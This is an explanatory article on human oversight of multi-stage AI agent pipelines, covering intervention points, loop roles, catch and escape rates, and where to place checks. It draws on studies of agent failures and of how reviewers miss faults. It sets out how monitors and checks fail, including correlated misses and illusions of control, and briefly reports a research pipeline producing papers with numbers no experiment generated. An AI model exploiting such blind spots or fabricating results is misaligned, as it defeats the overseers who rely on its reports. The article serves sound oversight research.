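# Human oversight of multi-stage automated AI systems: where people intervene, what they need, and whether it works

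## Multi-stage automated systems and the people who oversee them

A multi-stage automated system does a job in a sequence of stages, each using the output of earlier ones. Many newer systems consist of AI agents, which are programs built around a large language model, the kind of AI that produces text and code. Agents choose their own steps and use tools such as a web browser or a command line. In such a system, one agent might plan the work, another carry it out, and a third check it. Human oversight means that people monitor a multi-stage system and intervene when it goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges the effectiveness of oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm.

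An intervention point is a place in the sequence where a person can inspect, change, approve, reject or stop the work. A reviewer judges a particular item at that point, such as a plan or a finished output. A supervisor watches the running system and may step in at any time.

### A software pipeline and an early mistake

Suppose a subscription business uses a four-stage AI pipeline that plans software changes, writes the code, tests it and releases it. The business asks the pipeline to delete the records of customers who have closed their accounts. The planning agent finds that closed accounts have no renewal date, so it writes a plan to delete every record without one. But customers who bought a lifetime subscription have no renewal date either. The coding agent implements the plan exactly. The testing agent creates a dozen sample customers on the same assumption that only closed accounts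 lack a renewal date, and every test passes. The release stage then runs the code on the live database and deletes the lifetime subscribers' records too.

At the planning stage, the mistake is a single sentence that anyone who remembers the lifetime subscriptions would question. At the next stage, it is a condition in a database query, and the code is valid. By the end, the reviewer sees a page of passed tests that doesn't show the mistake.

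The example is invented, but real runs go wrong in much the same way. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated each step of 1,184 failed runs of coding agents, where a step is one turn of reasoning and action. The median run lasted 27 steps, and half of the runs had made the decisive error by step 7. They typically passed the point from which they never recovered around step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble came around step 16. In one run, the agent tried to move into a project folder, and the command failed without any message. The agent assumed it had worked, built a website in the wrong place, and discovered the mistake only at step 23, when it tried to save the work. The seven models in the study date from 2025, so the step counts are a poor guide to newer ones. Early errors are not always fatal, since 71% of the successful runs had recovered from at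 least one.

An error can become harder to detect as later stages build on it. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) chained four agents (a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer) to produce financial reports, and planted 346 wrong numbers in the researcher's output. In their example, the researcher's output gives a cost of $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3% rise from the wrong figure, the writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruption, and the reviewer, which has no source documents, approves the reasoning. An AI model that looked for suspicious claims flagged 72.0% of the planted errors in the first stage's output and 50.9% in the last. The detection rate of a simple program that compared the numbers with the sources also fell, from 91.9% to 67.1%. Most of the decline occurred when figures were turned into calculations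 and calculations into prose. The study used planted numerical errors, older models and automated checkers, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well a human reader would do, though a person given only the final prose would be missing the same information.

The record often contains evidence contradicting the mistake before the run fails. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found such evidence in 72% of them. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. In the deletion example, the evidence would be a row marked "lifetime" that the coding agent printed to the screen and passed over. These shares are approximate because an AI model annotated the runs and no human checked its labels.

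It is less clear whether the plan is usually to blame. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) traces the vast majority of unrecoverable failures to a flawed plan in the first step, although the planners' error rates ranged from under 1% to about 40% depending on the model and the task. Wang and colleagues traced the failure to planning or similar deliberation in 24 of their 95 runs, and to the execution of a step in 34. Early errors are also hard to find by working back from the failure. The diagnostic tool in *TrajAudit* (2026) found the decisive error in only 19–26% of cases when it lay in the first fifth of a coding run, compared with 54–57% when it lay near the middle. When the tool picked the wrong step, it mostly picked a later one.

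### In, on and over the loop

Writers on oversight classify human roles by their relation to the system's loop of deciding and acting. A person in the loop approves each step before it takes effect. A person on the loop watches the system run and may intervene. A person over the loop sets limits beforehand and audits the results. The tutors in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) did the auditing part of this last role by reading records of students' chats with an AI system and giving structured feedback on its answers.

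*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a person in the loop from a person on the loop by what happens if they do nothing. When someone is in the loop, the process produces no result without their contribution. When someone is on the loop, the process runs by default, but they can divert it. The two roles can look almost identical on a screen. For example, a developer is in the loop if a release waits until she clicks "approve", and on the loop if it goes out in ten minutes unless she clicks "cancel".

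Baum and Laux have no separate category for the third role. They treat limits set in advance and periodic audits as two further modes of being on the loop, and observe that both act on the process rather than on individual decisions. An audit on Friday would come too late to stop Tuesday's release from deleting customers. A cap of a hundred deletions per release would have limited the damage, but only if somebody had thought to set one. One person may well fill all the roles, writing the cap, watching the tests and approving the release.

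In practice, designers seem to require human approval selectively. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) finds that 36% of the loops in a public collection for coding agents include human approval, concentrated on actions that are destructive or financial, affect live systems, or reach outside parties.

None of the labels indicates how well the person does the job. Under Baum and Laux's definition, someone whose signature is required is a gate, even if signing has become routine. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that the phrase "human in the loop" is now used to make systems look safe, and that it hides what the person does and achieves.

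### What overseers do in practice

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) identifies four forms of oversight work from interviews with 17 experienced software developers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. All but one of the developers used coding agents several times a week or more.

Developers first set controls before the agent has a task. They choose how much autonomy it gets, write a standing file of project instructions, or keep a list of things it must never delete. Some put a lot of time into this, while others keep the default settings. The next stage is joint planning, in which developer and agent draft the plan together. Developers divide the job into small pieces that they can test separately, and sometimes write the crucial lines of code themselves.

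Real-time monitoring was rare. Most participants did not try to follow the agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who looked mostly glanced. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small; on production software, an agent typically finished within a minute. Review after the agent had finished got the most discussion. One developer read and approved every line of code going into a larger system, while another was content to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

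The four forms do not match the loop labels one to one. Advance control counts as "over the loop" and live monitoring as "on the loop". Review afterwards puts the developer "in the loop" if the code can't be released until the review is decided, and "over the loop" if the code is already live.

Developers also took shortcuts in review, such as treating a good plan as an accurate account of what the agent then did, and treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct. The faulty deletion would pass both checks, because the agent followed its plan exactly and the tests relied on the same assumption as the plan. Several participants did say that relying on passing tests is only as good as the tests themselves.

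Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the company that employed the researchers, and most of the 17 had generous budgets and early access to tools. The interviewers asked what people did before, during and after a run, so the division into four forms partly reflects the questions. The study is useful as a list of where oversight work happens, but it did not measure how many faults that work caught.

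### Measuring a check

Measuring that takes three numbers. Suppose the pipeline produces 1,000 changes, of which 50 are faulty, and a reviewer examines each one before release. She stops 40 of the faulty changes and mistakenly stops 95 of the 950 sound ones.

- Her **catch rate**, the share of real faults that she detects, is 40/50, or 80%.
- Her **false alarm rate**, the share of sound items that she wrongly flags, is 95/950, or 10%.
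- Ten faulty changes get through, so the **escape rate**, the share of all items released with an undetected fault, is 10/1,000, or 1%.

If *f* is the share of items that are faulty and *c* the catch rate, the escape rate is *f* × (1 − *c*), here 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01. It therefore depends on the pipeline as well as on the reviewer. (Singh and Pawar use "escape" differently, for the share of faults that get past a check, which is 1 − *c*.)

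A catch rate alone can mislead, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every fault but is useless. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection problem, in which a person gathers cues until they seem to warrant intervening. Someone who intervenes on weaker cues will catch more faults but also raise more false alarms. These false alarms accumulate quickly because sound items usually far outnumber faulty ones. For example, 95 of the reviewer's 135 flags were wrong.

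Two human tendencies lower the catch rate. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Dhanorkar and colleagues saw signs of it in developers working in areas they didn't know well. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, and told them, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." His case is milder than the definition because he had no contrary evidence to ignore, but he also didn't know Go well enough to find any. The vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's ability to detect rare events the longer they watch for them.

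### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued against the usual way of automating industrial plants, drawing partly on the already familiar finding that people are poor at monitoring. She noted that designers may regard human operators as unreliable and automate as much as possible. The operator is then left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, including the hardest one, taking over when the automatic control fails.

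Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill and an understanding of the process, both of which fade without use. It also requires knowing what the plant is currently doing. Operators of manually run plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for this, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than on an ordinary day, despite having had less practice than someone who runs a plant manually.

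Monitoring is no easier, since vigilance studies cited by Bainbridge found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for rare events beyond about half an hour. Automatic alarms can do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. The plant uses a computer because it makes decisions better or faster than the operator, so the operator cannot check them one by one and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

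This short paper reasons from earlier studies of process plants and flight decks and reports no experiment of its own. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the same irony holds for AI agents, on evidence it calls emerging. In one respect, a software pipeline is easier to oversee than an aircraft. Bainbridge advised automatic shutdown wherever that is simple and cheap, and a pipeline can be paused before release for as long as anyone likes. Once the release has run, that advantage is mostly gone. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. That worry applies well to coding agents, since 13 of the 17 developers in the interview study had been programming for seven years or more and so had learned to program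 before these agents existed.

Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. A developer who is given a tidy plan, a page of passed tests and an "approve" button at the end of the deletion pipeline may well change nothing. If she saw the plan on the first day, next to a list of the customers it would delete, she might stop it within a minute. The question for any such system is therefore whether adding a person reduces harm, at which point in the sequence, and under what conditions.

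## Calculating where in the sequence a check pays

A designer who has to choose between a reviewer after the plan, after the code or after the tests can start by listing the stages. For each stage, the list needs the share of items that pick up a new fault there, the cost of checking an item, the cost of repairing a fault on the spot and after release, and whether anyone can undo the next action. For the pipeline that deleted the lifetime subscribers, it might look like this, with invented figures:

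| Stage | Items given a new fault | Cost of a check | Repair at this stage | Repair after release | Next action, and whether anyone can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4% | $10 | $5 | $3,000 | Writing code: yes, by discarding it |
| Coding | 3% | $60 | $80 | $3,000 | Testing on sample customers: yes |
| Testing | 1% | $20 | $80 | $3,000 | Deleting live records: only from a backup |

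The fault rates are the hardest figures to get for a new system, because a short clean record is weak evidence of a low rate. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) applies Laplace's rule of succession to deliveries of factory parts. If a buyer starts with no idea of the fault rate, the chance that the next delivery is sound after *n* sound ones in a row is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). By that rule, after ten clean runs of a new coding agent, the next run still has a one-in-twelve chance of being faulty.

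### Deming's all-or-none rule

The statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed a simple test in *Out of the Crisis*, his 1986 book on industrial quality. The test divides the cost of inspecting one item by the cost of letting a fault through. Deming recommended inspecting every item if the fault rate is higher than this ratio, and none if it is lower.

SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) repeats two of his examples. A television maker paid $0.30 to test each integrated circuit, and repairing a finished set with a bad circuit cost $30, so the break-even fault rate was 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were faulty, yet the company tested them all, wasting nearly $18 on each 60-circuit television. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500. The actual error rate was 0.1%, above the break-even rate of 0.05%, so checking every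 transaction was cheaper.

The rule is all-or-none because Deming assumed that every item has the same fault rate. Whichever option is cheaper for one item, inspecting it or skipping it, is then cheaper for all of them, so mixing the two costs more. He also assumed that a later test would stop any product with a bad part, so a missed fault only had to be repaired in the workshop. In a pipeline without a reliable later test, a missed fault is released. Baudin notes that the cost of a released fault is hard to assess because most of it is damage to the company's reputation.

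"Inspect nothing" still means looking at enough items to know that the fault rate is steady. The inspection engineer Emmanuel Papadakis (1985) applied the rule between the steps of a process as well as to incoming parts. Deming hoped that manufacturers would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting every item, but in several of Papadakis's examples they never did.

A human reviewer also misses things. With *f* for the fault rate and *c* for the catch rate as before, let *k* be the cost of a check, *r* the cost of repair now and *R* the cost of repair later. Without the check, faults cost *f* × *R* per item on average. With it, the cost is *k* + *f* × *c* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *c*) × *R*. Subtracting one from the other shows that the check pays when

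*f* × *c* × (*R* − *r*) > *k*,

or fault rate times catch rate times loss avoided exceeds the cost of the check.

If a reviewer catches half the planning faults in the table, checking the plan saves 0.04 × 0.5 × $2,995, or about $60 per item, and costs $10. Catching half the new coding faults saves only about $44 per item, less than the $60 a code review costs, so the code review would also have to catch some planning faults to be worth doing. If the company would notice a wrong deletion and could restore the records from a backup for $200, checking the plan would save only $3.90 per item, less than its $10 cost.

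False alarms add to the cost of a check, sometimes a lot. Chevalier and Wein (1997), in *Inspection for Circuit Board Assembly*, report that about 55% of the components rejected in one test at a Hewlett-Packard factory were good. They assumed that a false alarm cost as much as a real fault, because finding the source of a problem cost far more than fixing it. If *a* is the false alarm rate and *w* the cost of investigating a sound item, the right-hand side of the inequality becomes *k* + (1 − *f*) × *a* × *w*.

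### When three checks are worse than one

Suppose each of three stages introduces a fault in 10% of the sound items it receives. Without checks, 0.9³ or 72.9% of items come out sound and 27.1% faulty. One final check that catches 60% of the faulty items misses the other 40%, so 10.8% of all items are still faulty.

With a 60% check after every stage, the first check reduces the faulty share from 10% to 4%. The second stage raises it to 13.6% by adding faults to a tenth of the sound items, and the second check reduces it to 5.4%. After the third stage and check, the faulty share is 6.0%.

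But the reviewer now has three times as many checks to do. If the extra load cuts her catch rate to 25%, the three checks leave 16.0% of items faulty, which is more than the single careful check leaves.

| Arrangement | Faulty after stage 1 and any check | After stage 2 and any check | After stage 3 and any check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 10.0% | 19.0% | 27.1% |
| One 60% check at the end | 10.0% | 19.0% | 10.8% |
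| A 60% check after every stage | 4.0% | 5.4% | 6.0% |
| A 25% check after every stage | 7.5% | 12.6% | 16.0% |

Three checks beat a single check at the end that catches 60% of faults if each of the three catches more than about 41%. The fall in the catch rate to 25% is an assumption, and real reviewers may instead slow down and build up a queue. The calculation also assumes that someone repairs every fault the reviewer catches, that repairs add no new faults, and that a fault missed at one check is as easy to catch at the next as any other.

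On these figures, a reviewer with time for only one check would leave the fewest faulty items by checking at the end. A single 60% check after the first stage would leave 22.2% of items faulty, and one after the second stage 16.8%, because neither can catch faults that don't exist yet. An early check may still be better if faults are easier to repair at that point, if an irreversible action comes in the middle of the sequence, or if the early check catches a larger share of faults, as it did in Singh and Pawar's financial reports.

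### Placing checks by dynamic programming

Operations researchers have studied this problem in factories since the 1960s. *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* (Lindsay and Bishop, 1964) let both the location and the amount of inspection vary, and showed that the cheapest plan lies at an extreme point, or corner, of the range of possible plans. *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans* (White, 1966) showed that, under certain conditions, the best plan at each stage is to inspect the whole batch or none of it, as in Deming's rule. That leaves 2ⁿ plans for *n* stages, or 8 for three stages and more than a million for twenty.

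Both papers used dynamic programming, which finds the cheapest plan without calculating the cost of every possible plan. It works backwards from release, because the best decision at the last check depends only on how many faults arrive there. In the earlier three-stage example, with a 60% catch rate and $5 per check, suppose a repair costs $10 after the first stage, $20 after the second and $40 after the third, and each faulty item released costs $200.

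1. **Last check.** If a share *p* of items arrives faulty, skipping the check costs 200*p* dollars per item. Checking costs 5 + 0.6 × 40*p* + 0.4 × 200*p*, or 5 + 104*p*. Checking is cheaper when *p* is above 5.2%.
2. **Middle check.** The third stage alone makes at least 10% of items faulty, so the last check will always be worth doing. Including its cost, skipping the middle check costs 15.4 + 93.6*p* and doing it costs 20.4 + 49.4*p*. Checking is cheaper when *p* is above 11.3%.
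3. **First check.** Here *p* is 10%. Skipping the check sends 19% of items to the middle check faulty, and the total comes to $29.79 per item. Doing the check brings the total to $32.72.

The cheapest plan therefore skips the first check and does the other two. Doing only the final check would cost $33.18 per item, and doing no checks would cost $54.20.

Yet the first check would have passed the simple inequality, since 0.1 × 0.6 × $190 is $11.40, well above its $5 cost. The inequality overstates the saving because it counts every fault caught early as a fault kept from release, when the later checks would have caught most of them. With those checks in place, the first one saves only about $2. If faults from the first stage became hard to see, and the later checks caught only a fifth of them, the first check would save more than its $5 cost. A designer therefore needs to know how well each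 check catches faults from each earlier stage.

In *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* (1974), Eppen and Hurst extended the method to inspectors who make mistakes. They proved that the lowest achievable cost at each stage is piecewise linear and concave, so its graph is made of straight segments that get less steep. The example has this shape because the cost follows the line for skipping until the line for checking drops below it. Usually a single threshold, like the 11.3% above, separates the range where inspecting is best from the range where skipping is, but they found that this doesn't always hold.

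If inspection is perfect, every item leaves a check without faults, and what happened earlier no longer matters. Choosing where to inspect is then a shortest-route problem, in which the points are checks and the distance between two points is the cost of running unchecked between them. White solved the problem in this form in *Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort* (1969). An imperfect check passes some faults on, so the calculation has to include them, and repeating a check may be worthwhile. In *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy* (1982), Ballou and Pazer distinguished "predictable" inspectors, whose error rates are known and constant, from "erratic" ones, whose performance varies at random. A reviewer who catches fewer faults on busy days is closer to the erratic kind.

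Many later models left out inspector error. In the survey by Shetwan, Vitanov and Tjahjono (2011), *Allocation of quality control stations in multistage manufacturing systems*, more models assumed perfect inspection than allowed for both misses and false alarms. Rezaei-Malek, Mohammadi and colleagues (2018) reviewed 89 papers in *A review on optimisation of part quality inspection planning* and called error-free inspection unrealistic. They also found that researchers had neglected the time items spend waiting for inspection, a serious omission when the inspector is a busy person.

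Rezaei-Malek and colleagues repeat a warning that dynamic programming becomes impractical as the number of possible plans grows, though Shetwan and colleagues had noted that papers making this claim offered no evidence for it. Few AI pipelines will have this problem. Shetwan and colleagues' program calculated the cost of all 1,024 plans for a ten-stage line in about two minutes, on the computers of the time. Having several kinds of fault adds more computation than having several stages, because the calculation must track each kind separately. With ten possible levels for each of six kinds, there are a million combinations at every stage.

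Chevalier and Wein tried the method at the Hewlett-Packard factory, which put every circuit board through three tests: one of the individual components, one of the working board and one of the finished product. Inspection made up about half of the manufacturing cost. The model's solution was to drop the second test for one type of board, drop the first for another, and keep only the second for a third. The estimated savings in inspection cost were 20%, 6.5% and 23% respectively.

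Those figures come from the model. Chevalier and Wein could not calculate the true optimum because the factory had always tested everything, so nobody knew how many faults would reach the later tests if it dropped an earlier one. Chevalier and Wein also found that some component tests were useless, because the measurement error was larger than the real differences between parts. The engineers later dropped the component test for several new boards, although managers had been leaning towards using it more. They believed this saved money but could not isolate the effect.

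A company that has only reviewed finished output has the same problem, because it has no catch rate for a review of the plan. Published research on AI pipelines is unlikely to supply one. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of monitoring, auditing and control in machine-learning systems, including automatic gates that block a release. Many proposed a design or built a prototype, but fewer evaluated one in realistic production settings.

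### When two checks miss the same fault

The value of a second check depends on whether it misses the same faults as the first. If check A misses a share *m*<sub>A</sub> of all faults, then

share missed by both = *m*<sub>A</sub> × (share of A's misses that B also misses).

The last term equals B's ordinary miss rate, *m*<sub>B</sub>, only if B catches the faults A missed at the same rate as the rest. In that case, the errors are independent and the miss rates multiply. Two independent checks that each catch 60% of faults together miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If B misses everything that A misses, the second check adds nothing and the pair still misses 40%.

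Two reviewers who never confer can still make dependent errors, because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose that half of all faults are easy, with a 90% catch rate, and half are hard, with a 30% catch rate. Each reviewer catches 60% overall. Together they miss 1% of the easy faults and 49% of the hard ones, which averages 25%, compared with 16% if their errors were independent. In the three-stage example, this mixture would raise the share of faulty items after three 60% checks from 6.0% to about 8%.

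Checks are even more likely to miss the same errors when they rely on the same information. The tests in the deletion pipeline relied on the planner's assumption, so they would pass no matter how many times they were run. A reviewer with a list of the accounts about to be deleted has a much better chance of catching the error than a second reviewer reading the same plan. Designers have to measure how often people and automated checks miss the same errors, because multiplying their miss rates will usually underestimate how many errors get past both.

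### Sending only some items to a person

Deming's rule treats all items alike because they all have the same fault rate and cost of failure. If a designer can tell risky items from safe ones, the inequality applies to each item separately, and an item should go to a person when its fault probability times the catch rate times its avoidable loss exceeds the cost of the check.

Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors and each check costs $20. If a change to a button's wording has a 10% chance of being wrong and an error would cost $50, reviewing it saves an average of $4, so the change should go through without review. If a deletion has a 1% chance of being wrong and an error would cost $100,000, reviewing it saves an average of $800. Routing by expected savings would therefore send the deletion to the reviewer, while a rule that picks whatever the AI is least sure about would send the button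 change.

Routing by uncertainty has a worse problem when the system is confidently wrong. Suppose a pipeline produces 1,000 changes, 50 of them faulty, and sends the 200 it is least confident about to the same reviewer, who catches 80% of the faults she sees. If those 200 include 30 of the faulty changes, she catches 24. The system was confident about the other 20, so nobody reviews them. The whole arrangement therefore catches 48% of the faults, and 26 faulty changes go out instead of the 10 that would if she reviewed everything. She does a fifth of the work, which may be a reasonable trade if the missed faults do little harm.

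Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, offer a way to choose what to send that doesn't rely on the AI's stated confidence. They divide a decision into factors, let an AI system assess all of them, and ask a person about only a few. Their example is peer review of scientific papers, with ten factors such as originality and clarity. In the simplest version of their rule, the value of asking a person about factor *j* is

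*β*ⱼ² × Var(*H*ⱼ<sup>⊥</sup>).

*H*ⱼ<sup>⊥</sup> is the part of the human judgment on that factor that the AI's assessments cannot predict. Its variance, the residual uncertainty, is large when people's scores vary from paper to paper in ways the AI's assessments don't match. The coefficient *β*ⱼ measures how strongly *H*ⱼ<sup>⊥</sup> predicts the final decision. A designer estimates the variance and the coefficient from past cases in which both the AI and people assessed every factor, then sends people the factors with the highest values.

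The rule can pick one factor even when AI and people disagree more on another. If an AI scores every paper two points too high, subtracting two points fixes the error. But an AI that gives nearly every paper the same score for originality may be close to the human average while barely helping to identify the original papers, so a person has more to add there.

Tan and colleagues tested this on 3,408 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, from 2019 and 2021. With human judgments on three of the ten factors, their predictions of the average reviewer score came within 0.013 points of the accuracy they got with all ten. Rules based only on a factor's importance, or on disagreement between AI and people, did substantially worse. A language model extracted the human judgments from existing reviews, and no reviewers were questioned for the experiment. Tan and colleagues say this probably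 makes the results look better than they would be in practice.

This method can find a kind of question on which an AI is regularly and confidently wrong, provided that past human judgments reveal the pattern. It helps much less with an unusual error in a single case. On the ICLR data, the rule chose the same three factors for every paper, so it would not have singled out one paper with a strange flaw. The method also treats human judgments as correct, so it would miss any mistake that the people made too.

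Some high-confidence errors will turn up only if a person also checks a random sample of the items the system would have let through. In the example of 1,000 changes, 20 of the 800 confident ones are faulty, or 2.5%. A random sample of 40 confident changes would contain one faulty change on average, so it would stop few faults, but over many batches it gives the designer a fault rate for confident items. At 2.5%, with an 80% catch rate and a $20 check, reviewing a confident change pays whenever the avoidable loss is above $1,000. Any deletion that could cost more than that should go to the reviewer, even when the system's confidence is high.

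## Experiments on when people should step in

The calculations above depend on catch rates that few companies have measured. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers tested timing more directly by varying when a person steps into the same job and comparing the results.

### Seven schedules for one research pipeline

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven schedules of human input on a 23-stage pipeline that turns a research idea into a scientific paper. The pipeline searches the literature, proposes hypotheses, designs and runs an experiment, analyses the results and writes them up. It ran on ten topics under each schedule. Each finished paper got a score from 1 to 10, with 5 or more counting as acceptance.

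| Schedule | Stages with human input | Valid runs | Mean quality | Accepted, share of valid runs | Accepted, out of 10 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 8 | 4.03 | 25.0% | 2 |
| Three gates | Literature screening, experiment design, final quality check | 10 | 5.03 | 50.0% | 5 |
| Early only | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 | 4.28 | 37.5% | 3 |
| Late only | Result analysis, paper draft, final quality check | 6 | 5.08 | 50.0% | 3 |
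| Six chosen points | All the early and late stages above | 8 | 7.27 | 87.5% | 7 |
| Phase boundaries | Eight stages | 7 | 4.86 | 42.9% | 3 |
| Every stage | All 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 50.0% | 5 |

The published acceptance rates leave out runs that produced no valid paper. The last column counts those runs as failures, which narrows the six-point schedule's lead but doesn't remove it.

Compared with no help, early help alone raised mean quality by 0.25 points, late help alone by 1.05, and both together by 3.24. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the two kinds of help fixing different problems. Early help made the experiment feasible. On one topic, it cut a design from 240 combinations of conditions to 60 and specified suitable statistical tests. But a feasible experiment can still lead to a paper that claims too much. Late help kept the claims in line with the measurements, but it could not supply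 missing measurements. Across all the schedules, 11 of the 13 invalid runs stopped at the drafting stage, where the pipeline does not write a paper without usable results. Typical causes were missing software, a dataset that would not load, or a design too big for the time available. Someone who steps in after the experiment can do little about these.

In topic T10, for example, the task was to compare methods of cross-validation, which estimates how well a model will do on new data by testing it on data held back from training. Without help, the pipeline tried eight methods and recorded a bias of exactly zero for all of them. An automatic checker flagged the identical results, but the run continued. The numbers in the paper matched the logs, so it passed the check for invented figures. The paper scored 4.0, and a reader could not have learned from it which method to use.

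Under the six-point schedule, the pipeline received guidance to check that the methods gave different results and that a slow method would fit the time limit, and not to claim anything missing from the logs. This time it recorded distinguishable results for nine methods, and the paper stated its limitations and scored 8.0. At the writing stage, a reviewer could only have added a statement to the first paper that it had no answer. However, T10 compares no help with help at all six points, so it illustrates the explanation but doesn't test early and late help separately.

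The counts of valid runs support the explanation less well. If early help made experiments feasible, it should have produced more valid runs, but eight of ten were valid both with early help and with no help. Only six were valid with late help, although advice given after an experiment is unlikely to have ruined it. Differences of a run or two are probably chance. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues ran the pipeline three times per topic without help and kept the best result. It finished a paper on all ten topics, and three were accepted. Their mean quality was 5.62, higher than the score for every schedule in the table except the six-point one. Single runs depend so much on luck that ten topics are too few to rank the middling schedules.

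The study also had no live reviewers. Liu and colleagues wrote the expert interventions in advance and inserted them at the scheduled stages, so tired or careless reviewers cannot explain the poor result for input at every stage. They suggest that the many routine approvals added noise. This is hard to assess, because the every-stage schedule included the six chosen stages, and both schedules were meant to deliver the same advice at those stages. The number of interventions is also unclear. The paper's table lists 6 for the six-point schedule and 23 for every stage, while the text gives 19 and 29. The six-point schedule also allowed extra pauses when the system was unsure, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

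Another weakness of the scores is that papers containing invented numbers can be accepted. When Liu and colleagues switched off the check for such numbers, accepted papers rose from three to five out of ten, and three of those five contained numbers that no experiment had produced. Independent reruns would help settle how large the effect of timing is, but they are often difficult in this field. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, found that only 38% of 24 research systems came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

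### Editing the plan or approving the steps

Real users benefit much less from reviewing the plan early than a scripted expert does. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an AI assistant for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and planning a trip. The assistant first wrote a step-by-step plan and then turned each step into an action in a simulated environment. Half of the participants could edit the plan, and half could not. Within each half, some approved or corrected every action, while the rest let the assistant carry out the plan alone. This 2×2 design separates the effect of stepping in during planning from the effect of stepping in during execution.

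Editing made the plans slightly worse on average. On a five-point scale, unedited plans averaged 3.8 and edited ones 3.6 or 3.7, depending on the group. Three of the six plans started out perfect, and the average quality of all three fell. In the alarm task, people who left the plan unedited got a correct result 95% of the time if the assistant worked by itself and 89% if they supervised its actions. With editing, these figures dropped to 75% and 82%.

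Editing the plan did help with the currency task, in which the user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars. The plan put both transactions into one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step, so one transaction never happened. Nobody who received this plan unedited got a correct result, even if they approved each action, because by then they had no way to add a step. People had to fix the problem early, while they could still edit the plan. Most who had that chance missed the fault, and 10% to 13% succeeded.

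Supervising the actions significantly improved the result of one task, the trip. The plan was sound, but the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. Editing the plan could not have reliably prevented this, but someone watching the choice could overrule it. Among people with the unedited plan, supervision raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23%. Over all six tasks, the group that both edited the plan and supervised the actions had the most correct results, at 56%, but the group that did neither had 54%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

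He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan and each execution. They called trust calibrated when a person trusted a perfect plan or execution, or distrusted an imperfect one. Calibration was about 50% for plans and 65% for execution in all four groups, so neither kind of involvement improved it. When people saw a flawed plan that they could not edit, between 3% and 21% distrusted it, depending on the task and the group. One participant found planning hard and wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

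People who edited plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and those who supervised the actions reported more effort. Both groups were also less confident about the stage they had worked on. The calibration figures don't show that this drop in confidence was concentrated on the flawed plans, where it might have been useful.

The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old, and got about a third of the tasks wrong even with a perfect plan. That failure rate is weak evidence about current agents, but the participants' behaviour is more likely to carry over. Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and they often damaged good plans and trusted bad ones. The interface may have contributed, because it did not show how a step would become an action. He and colleagues suggest displaying the predicted action beside each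 step, so that users can see the effect of an edit before anything runs. In the currency task, a user would then have seen one transaction where there should have been two.

Liu and colleagues' scripted expert already had useful advice for the early stages, but these participants had to find the faults themselves. The six-point result is therefore closer to what timely expert advice could achieve than to what a company should expect from whoever approves the plan.

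### Checking partway through

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied checks during a run. They began by watching eight people use existing agents for tasks such as booking travel and playing a cooking game. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. When the final result looked wrong, they typically searched the record from the start, step by step, for the error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited for the agent to redo the rest. Three participants could see that the cooking game had gone wrong but could not find the first mistake. They had seen the agent carry on after that mistake and assumed it would correct itself.

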